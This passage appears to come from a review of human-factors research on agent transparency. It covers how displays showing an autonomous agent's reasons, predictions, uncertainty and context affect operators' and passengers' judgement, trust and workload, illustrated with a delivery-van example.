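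Boyce and colleagues expected situation awareness to improve with each addition, but their results gave little support for this. They compared all three groups on four questions that everyone could answer from their display, such as which resources were currently green. The average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. The groups differed significantly when the four questions were tested together, but no follow-up comparison between particular groups was significant. The second and third groups also did not differ significantly on a larger set of questions.

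The question closest to asking for an explanation was why the robot's resources had fallen. The first group scored 31% on it, the second 86% and the third 79%. Boyce and colleagues left it out of the three-group comparison because the first group's display didn't contain the answer. The scores still show that participants could read the causes off the coloured zones, and that adding predictions and uncertainty didn't help.

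On one questionnaire, trust rose only in the second group, from 57.2 to 60.7, and fell slightly in the other two groups. The pattern across the groups was just significant (*p* = 0.045), but no comparison between individual groups was, and another trust questionnaire showed no such pattern. Boyce and colleagues recommend treating the experiment as a pilot because it had so few participants.

They also asked which parts of the display people had used or found useful. In the second group, 11 of the 15 named the coloured zones. In the third group, only three did, while 12 named the basic status icons and nobody named the predicted status or the uncertainty markings. In another route-planning task, the researchers had also seen people with a lot of information fall back on the basic display. If a designer adds predictions, operators may therefore stop using the reasons.

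This study did not test whether people judge decisions well, and a larger sample would not have changed that. The robot followed a fixed path, so it made no choices for participants to accept or reject. Someone could answer every question correctly and still be unable to tell a good route from a bad one.

Other experiments with squad robots gave mixed results. In *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2015) gave participants one of three amounts of information as they supervised a robot in simulated towns. They concluded that the extra information helped people calibrate their trust without adding too much workload, but did not support their situation awareness.

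*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* summarises a later experiment that did find an improvement. Each participant used four displays while also watching the surroundings for threats. The second display added the robot's main motive to what the first showed, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty. Adding the predictions to the motive helped participants understand the robot's reasoning and foresee what would happen to it. Adding uncertainty brought no further improvement.

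Predictions helped people understand the robot's reasons, which is a little surprising. The display showed the motive as a small icon for something like saving time, and this may have meant little to participants until they could see the downsides of the robot's choice. The improvement in foresight is easier to explain, since the display now contained the forecasts that participants were asked about.

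### Deciding whether a plan is right

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants played the operator of several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative, and the participant chose between them. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of information from outside the agent, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report.

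Participants received some of that information before the mission, in messages mixed with irrelevant ones. To spot a wrong plan, they had to connect what they had read with what the agent was proposing. The operator in the toll-tunnel example has to do the same.

The simplest display showed only the basic plan, such as which boat would search which sector. The next added the agent's reasons in a text box and in a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The last also showed uncertainty, using transparent wedges and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

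*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, reports how often participants chose correctly. The plan-only figures below follow from the gains it reports, and the bottom row combines the two rates, weighted for five sound and three wrong recommendations.

| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
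|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound recommendation | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected a wrong recommendation | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Correct choices in eight missions | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

Accepting every recommendation would have been right in five missions out of eight, and participants who saw only the plan did barely better. Adding reasons reduced both misses (accepting a bad plan) and false alarms (rejecting a sound one). Adding uncertainty then reduced misses from 33% to 19%, while false alarms stayed about the same. This suggests that the uncertainty display didn't simply make people more suspicious, since they would then have rejected more sound plans too.

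This design tests judgements of appropriateness more directly than Boyce and colleagues' squad-robot study, in which participants could only be right or wrong about facts on the screen. Here, participants had to act on their judgement, and because some recommendations were wrong, they could err by accepting a wrong one or rejecting a right one. The right answer also depended on what the agent and the participant knew between them, which is the standard an appropriate decision has to meet.

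The experiment still made the task easier than an operator's usual work. The agent was wrong in more than a third of the missions, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and anyone who rejected a plan had an alternative ready. Bhaskara also notes that the information behind the agent's explanations was always accurate. The results therefore don't show what happens when an explanation is based on inaccurate information.

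It is also unclear which part of the last display accounted for its effect. Bhaskara describes it as adding uncertainty, while *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes it as adding predictions that included uncertainty. Stowers and colleagues separated predictions from uncertainty in a follow-up with a slightly different screen. One display showed the plan and reasons, a second added predictions, and a third then added uncertainty.

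*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that participants again did best with the fullest display. Bhaskara is more cautious, because an earlier account of the follow-up omitted the statistics needed to tell whether the differences were significant. In that account, the display that helped people most also received the lowest usability ratings. The follow-up had no plan-only display, so it can't be used to confirm how much the reasons contributed.

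The uncertainty display paired an uncertainty with the agent's assumption about it. This detail may be more useful to designers than the averages. For one mission, the display showed that the length of a search was uncertain and that the agent assumed the missing man "will be found quickly." An operator who has heard from a witness can check that assumption, but she can do much less with a message that the agent is 70% confident.

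### How to show uncertainty

People often misread probabilities. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but Chen and colleagues point out that it raises the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1. Failures fall from five in a hundred to one, which matters a great deal to someone responsible for a hundred vans.

People's choices also depend on whether a display describes the outcome as a gain or a loss. They tend to take bigger risks to avoid a certain loss. For military displays, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend giving the chance that a mission will succeed rather than the chance that it will fail. That may work for choosing between plans, but an operator looking for the one bad detour among many good ones may need to see the failures. "Late on 1 trip in 10" and "on time on 9 trips in 10" contain the same information, and a designer can test which leads to fewer misjudgements.

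The evidence on display formats is mixed. Chen and colleagues describe an air traffic control study in which colours and symbols showing the limits of the automation's estimates helped people more than a single probability did, even when the display also explained the logic behind the probability. Adding the projected flight path to the graphics did not significantly improve accuracy. In a study of bets on basketball games, people made worse choices when they assessed numerical probabilities than when they used verbal cues. Chen and colleagues conclude that ranges and pictures are usually safer than bare numbers, and that operators need training to read either.

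For the van, a shaded band around the arrival time would show the range, and a broken line could mark the part of the route where the map is old. The broken line is probably more useful for judging the turn, because it shows the operator where the doubt comes from. Rovira and colleagues tried something similar with a planning aid, colouring each factor behind its advice green, yellow or red according to how reliable the information was. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people who had the colours than among people who didn't.

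A single symbol can contain too much information. Chen and colleagues discuss an icon that uses panels, colours and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. They object that users would have to memorise too many combinations, and that two icons with different meanings could look nearly the same.

### Why the findings differ

Bhaskara's review covers five sets of experiments published in 2015 and 2016. It concludes that showing an agent's reasons generally improves performance, while adding further information sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Chen or her co-authors took part in all of the experiments, so the results are not fully independent.

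Experiments disagree most clearly about whether adding information beyond the agent's reasons helps. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, showing uncertainty helped people reject wrong plans. In another experiment that Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a simulated squad of soldiers and a robot between checkpoints while trying to save fuel. They used less fuel when the display gave reasons than when it showed only the basic routes, but they used more when it added a forecast of total fuel use than when it gave reasons alone. In one of the experiments with a convoy-routing aid called RoboLeader, adding the time of a report to the reason for a detour removed the benefit of giving the reason, perhaps because participants couldn't tell whether an hour-old report of fog still mattered.

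These results are compatible if extra information helps people when it relates to a mistake they are making and they know how to use it. Mercado and colleagues' participants could act on a warning because they had other information to compare with the plan. When they were given the time of the fog report, they still had another question to answer. "Top level" means something different in each of these experiments, so a designer can learn very little from counting the experiments in which the top level worked.

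The studies also differ on response time. Mercado and colleagues found that people took no longer to decide with a fuller display, but participants in the follow-up did take longer. In the fuel-saving task, participants spent longer at each checkpoint when the display included reasons, but only in the second of two experiments. Nobody has isolated the cause. The follow-up moved most of the explanation into a separate area below the map, and participants may have spent longer reading it. A few extra seconds would matter little to a planner choosing between two search patterns, but they could use up all the time the van's operator has before the junction.

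Most of the SAT experiments found no increase in workload. Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, describes an exception, a study by Helldin and colleagues in which participants identified targets with no automated help, with the system's proposed answer, or with the answer and its reasoning. The fuller displays improved performance but increased decision time and workload. The display with the reasoning contained far more information than the other two, and participants thought more training would have made them faster. The amount of information on the screen may explain the longer decision times and higher workload better than the SAT level of that information.

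Small samples may also hide some of the extra effort. In Boyce and colleagues' study, the three groups had average workload scores of 38, 37 and 41, with a standard deviation of about 17. With 15 people in each group, a simple comparison of two groups would need a difference of roughly 13 points to reach significance. Effort could therefore have increased without the study finding a significant difference. Workload questionnaires can also miss effects such as the slower decisions in the follow-up.

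The benefit also seems to depend on how busy the operator is. According to Chan, the reliability colours that Rovira and colleagues tested helped only when the task was demanding. This suggests that a busy operator shouldn't always see less. A green or red mark beside each source may save her work if she has no time to check the sources herself, whereas a paragraph of reasons would give her more to do.

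The findings on trust vary even more. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that in two studies trust rose as displays showed more about the agent, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, one measure of trust was highest with the display that included uncertainty. These differences need not worry a designer much. The 2014 account of the SAT model warned against expecting trust to rise with transparency, because a display that shows an agent to be unreliable ought to lower trust.

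All of these experiments also built their displays by adding each level to the previous ones. None tested the combination that Chen and colleagues suggested for urgent decisions, which shows the action and predicted result but not the reasons. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that this combination was untested. An obvious risk is that, without the reasons, an operator may not notice that the agent is relying on something she knows to be false.

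### Fitting the content to the mistake

If the operator doesn't know what the van is doing, level 1 is enough. The label "Going to charge, then Mill Lane" corrects her belief that the van is driving away from the customer for no reason. The display can leave out battery chemistry and the prices at other charging stations.

If she lacks a fact the van has, the display should give her that fact and a way to check it, such as "Bridge closed until 4:00, says the city". The end time is more useful than the time of the report because she doesn't have to work out whether the closure still applies. She already knows a closed bridge is a reason to turn off, so showing the van's priorities would add nothing. An arrival time is worth adding only if she might otherwise think waiting at the bridge would be quicker.

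When the operator has the facts but misunderstands the van's priorities, she needs to see the trade-off it made. "2 km longer, 15 minutes sooner" combines a level 2 reason with a level 3 prediction. It compares the van's route with the one she expected on distance and time, the two factors that decided the choice. If both routes are equally safe and use the same amount of power, a chart of every factor would make the difference harder to see.

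Suppose instead that she has information the van lacks. The display can't show which fact is missing, because the van has no record of it, but it can show what the plan depends on: "Using toll tunnel to arrive by 6:00." If the deadline no longer applies, she needs a control that lets her remove it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes such controls in a military planning system, where operators can revise the constraints behind a plan.

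A confidence score would be a bad addition here. The display might correctly show a 98% chance of reaching the customer by six through the tunnel, but that deadline is out of date, and the score could still persuade the operator to approve the toll. The same is true of any other prediction that assumes the old deadline.

When the van's own data is weak, the display should show the uncertainty and where it comes from. With a message such as "Map of Park Street is a year old", the operator knows what to look up or whom to call. The designer should leave out the warning on streets where the map's age makes no difference, or operators will soon learn to ignore it. If the van can't detect the weakness, the display won't reveal it at any level, and the operator needs an independent source such as the camera feed.

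Often the designer won't know which of these mistakes an operator is about to make, and the agent's reasons are then the best starting point. Showing reasons reduced both kinds of error in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. In another study that Chan describes, explaining why an agent had acted improved people's understanding more than explaining what it would do in other situations or how to make it do something else. The designer can add the assumption most likely to be wrong and put the remaining detail behind a button.

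The assumption behind a decision should stay on the main screen. An operator who thinks the decision is fine has no reason to press a button to learn more, so a hidden assumption would reach mainly the people who were already suspicious. Predictions are safer to hide when the operator can work them out alone, or when they wouldn't change what the operator does.

Before adding another item to the display, the designer can ask which of the operator's wrong judgements it would change. If she can't name one, the item will probably distract the operator from something that matters. She can check her answer by running a trial without the item and seeing whether operators make more mistakes.

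## Fitting the display to the task and setting

The designer needs to know which facts about the task and its surroundings affect a decision, and when they do. For example, a warning about wet cameras is useful in heavy rain but takes up space needlessly on a dry day. A parcel's deadline matters when the van has to choose between a short road and a fast one, but not when one road is both.

Robotics researchers call such facts context. *Integrating Context into Artificial Intelligence* (Schaefer, Oh and colleagues, 2019) describes context as something that gives meaning to a situation, task or system state and can affect later decisions. The U.S. Army's *Scientists help Soldiers figure out what robots know* (2019), a news release about the same research, lists three kinds: environmental, mission and social. For the van, environmental context would include the weather and road closures, mission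 context the parcels and their deadlines, and social context the children leaving a school or a customer in a hurry.

Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges with Incorporating Context into Human-Robot Teaming*, found that researchers have several incompatible ideas of how a machine should represent context. Some treat it as a switch, so that a robot indoors looks for doors and furniture and ignores trees. Others treat it as a set of probabilities, so that in a kitchen a cup might be more likely than a spanner. In work on dialogue with robots, context usually means the state of the world and what has happened so far.

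Even the Army laboratory's own lists of what counts as context differ. The 2017 paper describes context as an abstraction from space, time, the mission and the robot's past behaviour, while the news release two years later categorises it differently. Kristin Schaefer-Lay, who worked on both projects, says in the release that researchers have "very different ideas about what is meant by context".

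A display can show only the context that the agent's software stores. Schaefer and colleagues point out that "outdoors" is enough context for some missions, while others need "forested" or a particular location. If an autonomous van's software records only "urban area, daytime", the display cannot show the operator that a bridge is closed.

### Listing the facts that change the decision

A designer can ask which facts of the setting change a particular agent's decisions without first defining context in general. She can start with one decision, such as leaving the main road, and list the facts that might affect it, taking the environment, the mission and the people involved in turn. Then she reruns the decision in simulation, changing one fact at a time.

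If the van stays on the main road when the bridge is open in the simulation, the closure belongs on the list. If the van still turns off, she can't rule out the closure yet, because the main road might also be flooded and either fact alone would make the van turn off. She has to change some facts together to find such cases.

A list for the van might begin like this.

| Fact | Kind of context | Effect on the van | When to show it |
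|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge closed | Environmental | Takes Park Street | While the bridge is on the route it would otherwise take |
| Heavy rain | Environmental | Keeps its route, but its cameras miss more | While it is raining on the route |
| Delivery due by 3:00 | Mission | Prefers the fast road to the short one | When the short road would make it late |
| School closing time | Social | None, because it has no rule for this | When the route passes the school at that time |

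The display should include the rain and the school even though neither changes the van's choice. Rain makes that choice less reliable, and operators may assume that the van takes the school into account.

The operator then sees only facts that are true now and bear on what the van is doing. The display leaves out a road closure across town because it doesn't affect this delivery. In an example from *Integrating Context into Artificial Intelligence*, a soldier reports a hostile threat in the area a robot is heading for. The robot could be expected to change its route and make finding the enemy its main objective. A supervisor who had missed the report would see only that the robot had left its path and dropped its task, so the display should show the report while the threat lasts.

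If the screen hides everything else and mentions no closure, the operator can't tell whether the roads are open or the van has stopped receiving traffic reports. Where confusing the two could cause problems, a short line such as "No closures reported at 2:10" is worth the space.

The list also goes out of date. Schaefer and colleagues argue that a fixed set of contexts is unlikely to be enough for robots that work among people for long periods, because they will meet situations that nobody specified. For example, a van that moves to a city with trams needs new entries for them. They planned to study context in a real setting with a driverless vehicle at Fort Bragg, a US Army base, and to use what they learned to design its display. Their paper has no results from that study.

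### Showing the conditions or explaining the decision

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, tested whether people judge a machine's advice better when they see the conditions it is working in or when they read its reasons. Each of their 180 participants, recruited online, played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars who had to approve or abort a probe's landing.

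For each landing, the participant saw six charts of the proposed trajectory, showing variables such as speed, heating and acceleration. Shading marked values as safe, risky or dangerous. The participant decided whether to go ahead, saw the verdict of an "AI Mission Computer", and then made a final decision. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right in 60% of the landings and to fail in particular weather conditions. Each participant judged ten landings without learning which decisions had been correct.

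Everyone saw the charts and the AI's verdict, and the four groups differed in what else they saw:

- The baseline group saw nothing more.
- The context group began each landing with three screens about the probe's position, the weather and the expected entry angle, and judged whether the conditions were safe enough for a landing.
- The explanation group received one sentence with each verdict, naming two or three of the charts. One such sentence warned that the heating looked risky and that the acceleration and landing figures looked particularly bad.
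- The last group received both the context and the explanation.

Participants in the baseline group made the correct final decision about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% in the three aided groups. Always following the AI would have been correct 60% of the time. Each aided group did significantly better than the baseline group, but the aided groups did not differ significantly from one another, so having both aids gave no measurable advantage over having one.

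Most of the remaining errors were probably misses. With an aid, participants' agreement with the AI's wrong verdicts fell towards 40%. At that rate, they would have accepted 1.6 of the four wrong verdicts in ten landings, which would account for most of the roughly two errors they made in total.

The clearest difference between context and explanation was that participants who had only the explanation changed their decision to match the AI's verdict slightly more often than those who had seen the context. Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context reduces overreliance, but their evidence is weak because their measure counts every change towards the AI, including those that corrected a participant's own mistake. The groups ended up about equally accurate, so the extra deference did no visible harm in this task.

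The statistics for this result also contain an error. The paper gives a *p*-value below 0.0001, but the test statistic beside it (*F* = 3.469) corresponds to about 0.02. That is still significant, but this test can't identify which of the four groups differed. Srivastava and Feigh also say that people who saw the context were better at working out when the AI failed. They reached this conclusion in an earlier experiment but report no measure of it in this one.

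After judging the conditions, participants in the context group also saw the AI's own judgement of them, which was always correct even when its later verdict on the landing was wrong. They may have done better because they had this reliable second opinion, or because they had to think about the weather before they saw the trajectory. The data for the baseline and context groups came from earlier experiments, so differences between the people recruited at different times could also have affected the comparison.

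The explanations were unusually easy to check because the charts they cited were on the screen, and when the AI was wrong, those charts were ambiguous or contradicted its verdict.

Context has a practical advantage because the designer can show the weather without extracting reasons from the algorithm. She still has to make sure that the operator knows what the weather implies. Participants in the experiment had watched training videos and had to get five of six practice landings right, with feedback, before they could start. Without such training, "Heavy rain" alone may mean little to the van's operator. She could see what to watch for if the display read "Heavy rain: cameras may miss pedestrians". The participants also had no time limit, unlike an operator whose van is nearing a junction.

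Trust stayed close to 1 on a scale from −3 to 3, with no significant differences between the groups, although participants with an aid made about one more correct decision in ten. Measuring trust alone would have missed this improvement.

### Passengers who can only press stop

Unlike the landing commander, a passenger in a driverless vehicle can see the road, but she has no plan to approve and usually no control except an emergency button. When the vehicle brakes or swerves, she has to judge within seconds whether it was right to do so.

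A passenger's display needs different content from a remote operator's, even for the same event. When a vehicle stops for a pedestrian, the remote operator may not know that the pedestrian is there. The passenger can see the pedestrian through the window but may want proof that the vehicle has detected the pedestrian too, as some of Hamid and colleagues' participants did.

Fröhlich, Schatz and colleagues (2019), in *What's the Robo-Driver up to?*, asked passengers what they would want on a screen. In their first survey, 56 people rode a driverless minibus in Vienna for ten minutes, at 10 km/h and with a trained operator on board, then looked at pictures of possible displays. Without a list to choose from, 57% asked for information about what the bus had noticed or why it was acting, and 42% mentioned ordinary travel information such as the next stop. One passenger wanted to see obstacles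 and their distance, to be sure the bus had detected them.

In the second survey, 77 people sat in the same model of bus, parked at a public exhibition, and watched a video of the road ahead. The bus either braked for a pedestrian or turned into a sharp bend later than a passenger would expect, a delay the researchers included to make people doubt the bus. Each participant watched one scene three times, with the explanation shown as text, as icons, or as an augmented-reality view that marked objects on a picture of the road.

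Participants rated text half a point easier to understand than augmented reality on a five-point scale, and they were slightly less ready to press the emergency button when shown text. But when they had to choose a favourite, 40% picked augmented reality, 30% text and 30% icons. Many of those who chose augmented reality had no strong preference or wanted to combine it with something else. Augmented reality marked the pedestrian, which showed participants what the bus had recognised but not what it would do next. Fröhlich and colleagues recommend combining the formats. A passenger display could, for example, outline the pedestrian and add the word "Stopping".

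The late turn was a sound decision that looked like a fault. One participant said the text "road makes a sharp turn to the right" made it unlikely that the bus had overlooked the bend. Even so, people who watched the turn rated their trust and the helpfulness of the display 0.74 points lower than people who watched the bus brake. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that passengers need such displays more for hazards than for directions. The ratings can't establish this, because nobody watched either scene without a display. The late turn itself may have lowered the ratings.

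Readiness to press the button was low, averaging 1.56 out of 5. A low score is desirable here because the bus never made a wrong decision, so every press would have been a false alarm. But the surveys had no scene in which pressing the button was correct, so the same score could come from a display that persuades passengers to accept any decision, even a wrong one.

*Assessing Alternate Approaches for Conveying Automated Vehicle 'Intentions'* (Basantis, Miller and colleagues, 2020) included such a scene. The researchers drove 37 people around a test track at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, in the back of a car with nobody in the driver's seat. A researcher in the front passenger seat pretended to be another participant and could take over if necessary. The car followed a programmed path and could not detect obstacles, but the researchers timed the display to match staged events,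 so passengers believed the car could detect them.

One group of passengers had no display. A second had a screen showing the car's path, pedestrians and roadworks. A third heard tones when the car started, braked or met a hazard, and a fourth had both the screen and the tones. Passengers with tones alone reported significantly more trust, comfort and safety than passengers with the screen alone. The screen-only group gave the lowest ratings, below even the group with no display.

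The researchers had expected the most detailed display to earn the most trust. They suggest that the screen drew attention to the car's faults, because passengers could compare the displayed path with the real road and see that the car was not keeping to the middle of its lane. If so, the lower trust was partly deserved, and a designer who chose the tones because passengers trusted them more would be hiding a real defect.

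Passengers' ratings of their own understanding were no better a guide. They rated the tones as communicating the car's planned path more clearly than the screen did, although the screen showed the path and the tones gave no information about it. Basantis and colleagues think people who liked the tones probably rated them highly on everything. The comparisons also count each person's repeated ratings separately, which may make the differences look more certain than they are.

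On the last trip, the car failed to signal an inflatable pedestrian in the road and ran it over. Only one of the 37 passengers pressed the stop button. The researchers had video of 17 passengers' faces in the 20 seconds before the collision. Five of the six passengers with only a screen showed no reaction, as did three of the five with no display and one of the six with tones, with or without the screen. Many of those with a screen had been staring at it.

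These numbers are too small to rank the displays, but they show why trust and judgement need separate measures. The screen-only group reported the least trust in the car, yet most of its filmed members let it drive into the pedestrian without showing alarm. A passenger can doubt a car in general and still assume the road is empty because it looks empty on the screen.

Passengers who did not press the button had also not always misjudged the situation. Some looked back and forth between the screen and the road and seemed to realise that something was wrong. Several later said they had thought the button was for emergencies inside the car, such as a passenger falling ill. A label such as "Press if the car has not seen a hazard" would have made its purpose clear. The display could also sit close to the windscreen, so that a passenger looking at it can still see the road.

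Showing the vehicle's surroundings can also raise trust. Häuslschmid, von Bülow and colleagues (2017), in *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, laid three visualisations over a driving scene: a miniature world, a human-like chauffeur, and the car's ordinary indicators as a baseline. The miniature world increased trust the most, and the chauffeur did not differ significantly from the baseline. The Virginia passengers may have reacted differently because they could compare their screen with a real car that was wandering in its lane.

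*Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* is about helping novices give up control to an unfamiliar machine, and more trust benefits someone who would otherwise refuse a safe car. The result doesn't show that the miniature world helped anyone notice a mistake by the car. Unlike a friendly face, though, the miniature shows passengers something they can compare with the road, so they could in principle notice that it is missing a cyclist.

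### Whether a design carries over to another setting

If displays have to fit the setting this closely, a design that works in one setting may be useless in another. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*. Researchers have extensively studied the signals that automated cars show to pedestrians, but it is unclear whether the findings apply to household or humanoid robots. It is also unclear whether the results of the landing experiment apply to other tasks, and Srivastava and Feigh acknowledge that they tested only one.

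Li and colleagues propose that designers build messages from reusable parts. They label each message by its transparency level, by the time span it covers (an immediate action, a short plan or a long-term goal) and by whether people see, hear or feel it. A delivery drone's beep as it descends is an audible message about its current state and an immediate action. If a drilling robot makes a worker's wristband vibrate before they move together, the vibration is a tactile message about a short plan. Li and colleagues say a sound that works in a warehouse will often work in healthcare with little change.

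Li and colleagues did not test this with users, and the example shows that the labels leave out details of the setting. A beep that warehouse workers notice at once may be lost among the alarms on a hospital ward, or wake the patients. Li and colleagues do advise designers to take account of noise, but designers have to look at the setting itself to do that. People can also interpret the labels differently. Li and colleagues put a robot's planned path at level 3, while in the SAT model the plan is at level 1.

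The labels are still useful for finding gaps. A designer who has labelled all the van's messages may notice that they are all visual, which is a poor choice for an operator watching 20 screens. The procedure is more likely to carry over to a new setting than the messages are. The designer of a hospital robot can list the facts that change its decisions, such as lifts and visiting hours instead of the van's bridges and deadlines. She then has to test the new messages on the people who will use them.

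### When the facts are about people

Social context is a harder problem because a machine often can't measure it. Bellotti and Edwards argue in their 2001 essay *Intelligibility and Accountability* that a system can't reliably determine what people want through sensors and inference. People improvise, their intentions and moods change, and they forget to update records of whether they are busy or available. A system that acts on inferences about them will therefore sometimes do the wrong thing even when its sensors work perfectly.

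Their example is a thermostat, which can measure the temperature but can't detect that the room is too hot for someone who has just been for a run. People cope because the thermostat shows its setting and lets them change it. The display also helps them find faults. If the room is sweltering and the setting looks reasonable, they can work out that the cooling has failed.

Bellotti and Edwards conclude that systems acting on context should show people "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it". For example, an autonomous delivery van might infer from an unanswered doorbell that nobody is home. If its display showed only "Returning to depot", the operator wouldn't see the reason. If it showed "No answer after two minutes, so returning to depot", the operator could object that this customer uses a wheelchair and needs longer to reach the door.

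An obvious reply is that a machine that defers to people on everything saves them no work. Bellotti and Edwards answer by matching the amount of control to the amount of doubt:

- If there is only slight doubt about what the person wants, the system acts and gives her an easy way to correct it.
- If the doubt is significant, it proposes an action and waits for her to confirm.
- If it has no real basis for a guess, it offers her a choice.

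They complain that Microsoft Word's automatic corrections allowed only the first of these, and made even that difficult, so users had to undo the same unwanted change repeatedly.

The essay offers an argument but no experiment, and machines have become much better at interpreting speech and text since 2001. But its central point doesn't depend on the technology, because however well the van interprets messages, it still won't have access to a customer's call to the operator's own phone.

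The scheme fails when the agent is wrongly confident, as do an agent's requests for help. The designer can reduce this risk by setting the rule in advance for each kind of inference, according to how serious a mistake would be. For example, when a parcel contains medicine, the rule could require the agent to wait for confirmation of any guess about whether the customer is home.

Deferring to people also takes time. An operator may have time to answer a question about a parcel, but a bus can't wait for its passengers to confirm that the person at the kerb means to cross. It has to brake based on its own prediction and show them that prediction afterwards. If the bus waits longer at a stop because it has inferred that a passenger is unsteady on her feet, a full explanation on a shared screen would reveal this to everyone on board. The screen could instead show "Waiting for passengers to sit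 down", which explains the delay without singling her out.

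## Fitting the display to what the operator already knows

Two operators watching the same van make the same turn may need different messages, because one may know something the other doesn't. An operator may lack facts about the task environment, such as a bridge closure, or about the agent's decision process, such as where the van gets its closure reports.

People learn about the city and the van separately. A dispatcher who has worked in the city for ten years may know every street but very little about the van, while the technician who set up the van's software may never have visited the city.

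Suppose the van turns off the main road and its display reads "Bridge closed, says the city". The effect depends on who reads it:

- The technician knows that the van avoids closed roads, but she hasn't heard about the bridge. The message informs her, and she lets the van carry on.
- The dispatcher has by now learned that the van avoids closed roads, and she took a call about this closure an hour ago. The message is redundant and costs her a few seconds.
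- A third operator used to supervise an older van, which confirmed every closure with other vans nearby. The new van relies on the city's reports alone. A driver has just told her that the bridge has reopened, but she assumes the van has checked and drops her correct objection. The message has misled her, although the city does say that the bridge is closed.

The operator who used the older van needs to learn how little the van has checked. She would have learned this from a display that read "City report from 1:30, not confirmed."

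Before playing a recorded decision, a designer can test what each operator knows about the roads by asking "Is the bridge open?" and what she knows about the van by asking "What will the van do if the bridge is closed?" If she gets only the first question wrong, she needs a display that shows whether the bridge is open. If she gets only the second wrong, she needs one that shows the rule the van follows when the bridge is closed.

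### Two convoy experiments

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on what happens when operators know more about their surroundings. Both used RoboLeader, the convoy-routing aid, and each had 60 participants with an average age of 21. Each participant supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone through three half-hour missions.

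Icons on a map marked possible hazards, such as a roadside bomb, dense fog or heavy traffic. When the convoy approached one, RoboLeader recommended a detour and the participant accepted or rejected it. Each participant received 18 recommendations, 6 of them wrong. A commander sent messages about whether a hazard was real or had cleared, but these were mixed with messages meant for other units. Participants therefore had enough information to catch every wrong recommendation, if they noticed it and connected it with the detour. Meanwhile, they had to look for threats on several camera feeds and answer questions about the situation.

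Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 20 participants to each of three displays. The first showed only that RoboLeader recommended a new route. The second added the reason, such as a possible bomb. The third also showed how old the report behind that reason was, for example one hour or six.

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the planned route, and participants knew nothing about the alternative except that it was at least as safe. In the second, it showed hazards on both routes, and the displays with reasons listed each hazard and whether RoboLeader had given it high, medium or low weight.

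The table gives the average for each group.

| | Recommendation only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards shown on the planned route only** | | | |
| Misses, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| False alarms, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Decision time (seconds) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
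| **Hazards shown on both routes** | | | |
| Misses, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| False alarms, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Decision time (seconds) | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

Wright and colleagues used misses to measure complacency, the tendency to go along with a machine without checking it. In the first experiment, participants who saw no reasons accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations. Those who saw the reason accepted fewer than one in five, a significant difference, and their false alarms hardly changed. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong recommendations, six had no reasons on their display.

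The map icon already showed these participants the hazard, but they learned from the reason which hazard RoboLeader was reacting to. A participant who had read that the bomb report was false could then see that the recommendation depended on it. If a designer had removed every fact that operators could find elsewhere on the screen, the display would have lost the most useful line in this experiment.

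Some of the apparent complacency may have been caution. Participants believed that the alternative route was at least as safe, so a needless detour would have seemed minor compared with the risk of hitting a bomb. But caution can't explain why adding one line of text cut misses by almost two thirds.

In the second experiment, showing the reason made almost no difference to misses, false alarms or correct decisions. Participants who weren't shown it accepted only one of the six wrong recommendations, so there were few misses to prevent. But they made nearly four false alarms each, and the reasons and weightings didn't reduce those.

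Reasons did not slow participants down in the first experiment. In the second, where the messages were much longer, participants took one to two seconds longer to decide when given reasons, but the difference was only marginally significant. The simulation paused while they decided. For the wrong recommendations in the first experiment, the average times are 3 to 4 seconds in one table and 7 to 8 in another. The shorter times are almost certainly a mistake, because correct and incorrect responses to those recommendations both averaged at least 6 seconds.

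Scores on the workload questionnaire also did not differ significantly between displays in either experiment. In the second experiment, participants who saw the agent's reasons had slightly smaller pupils than those who did not, which Wright and colleagues take as a sign of lower mental effort.

Trust was a misleading measure of how well people were judging. In the first experiment, the participants who made the fewest misses trusted RoboLeader least and rated it the least usable. A designer who chose the display that people said they trusted most would have rejected the best of the three. In the second experiment, trust hardly differed between displays.

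### More knowledge also brought more objections

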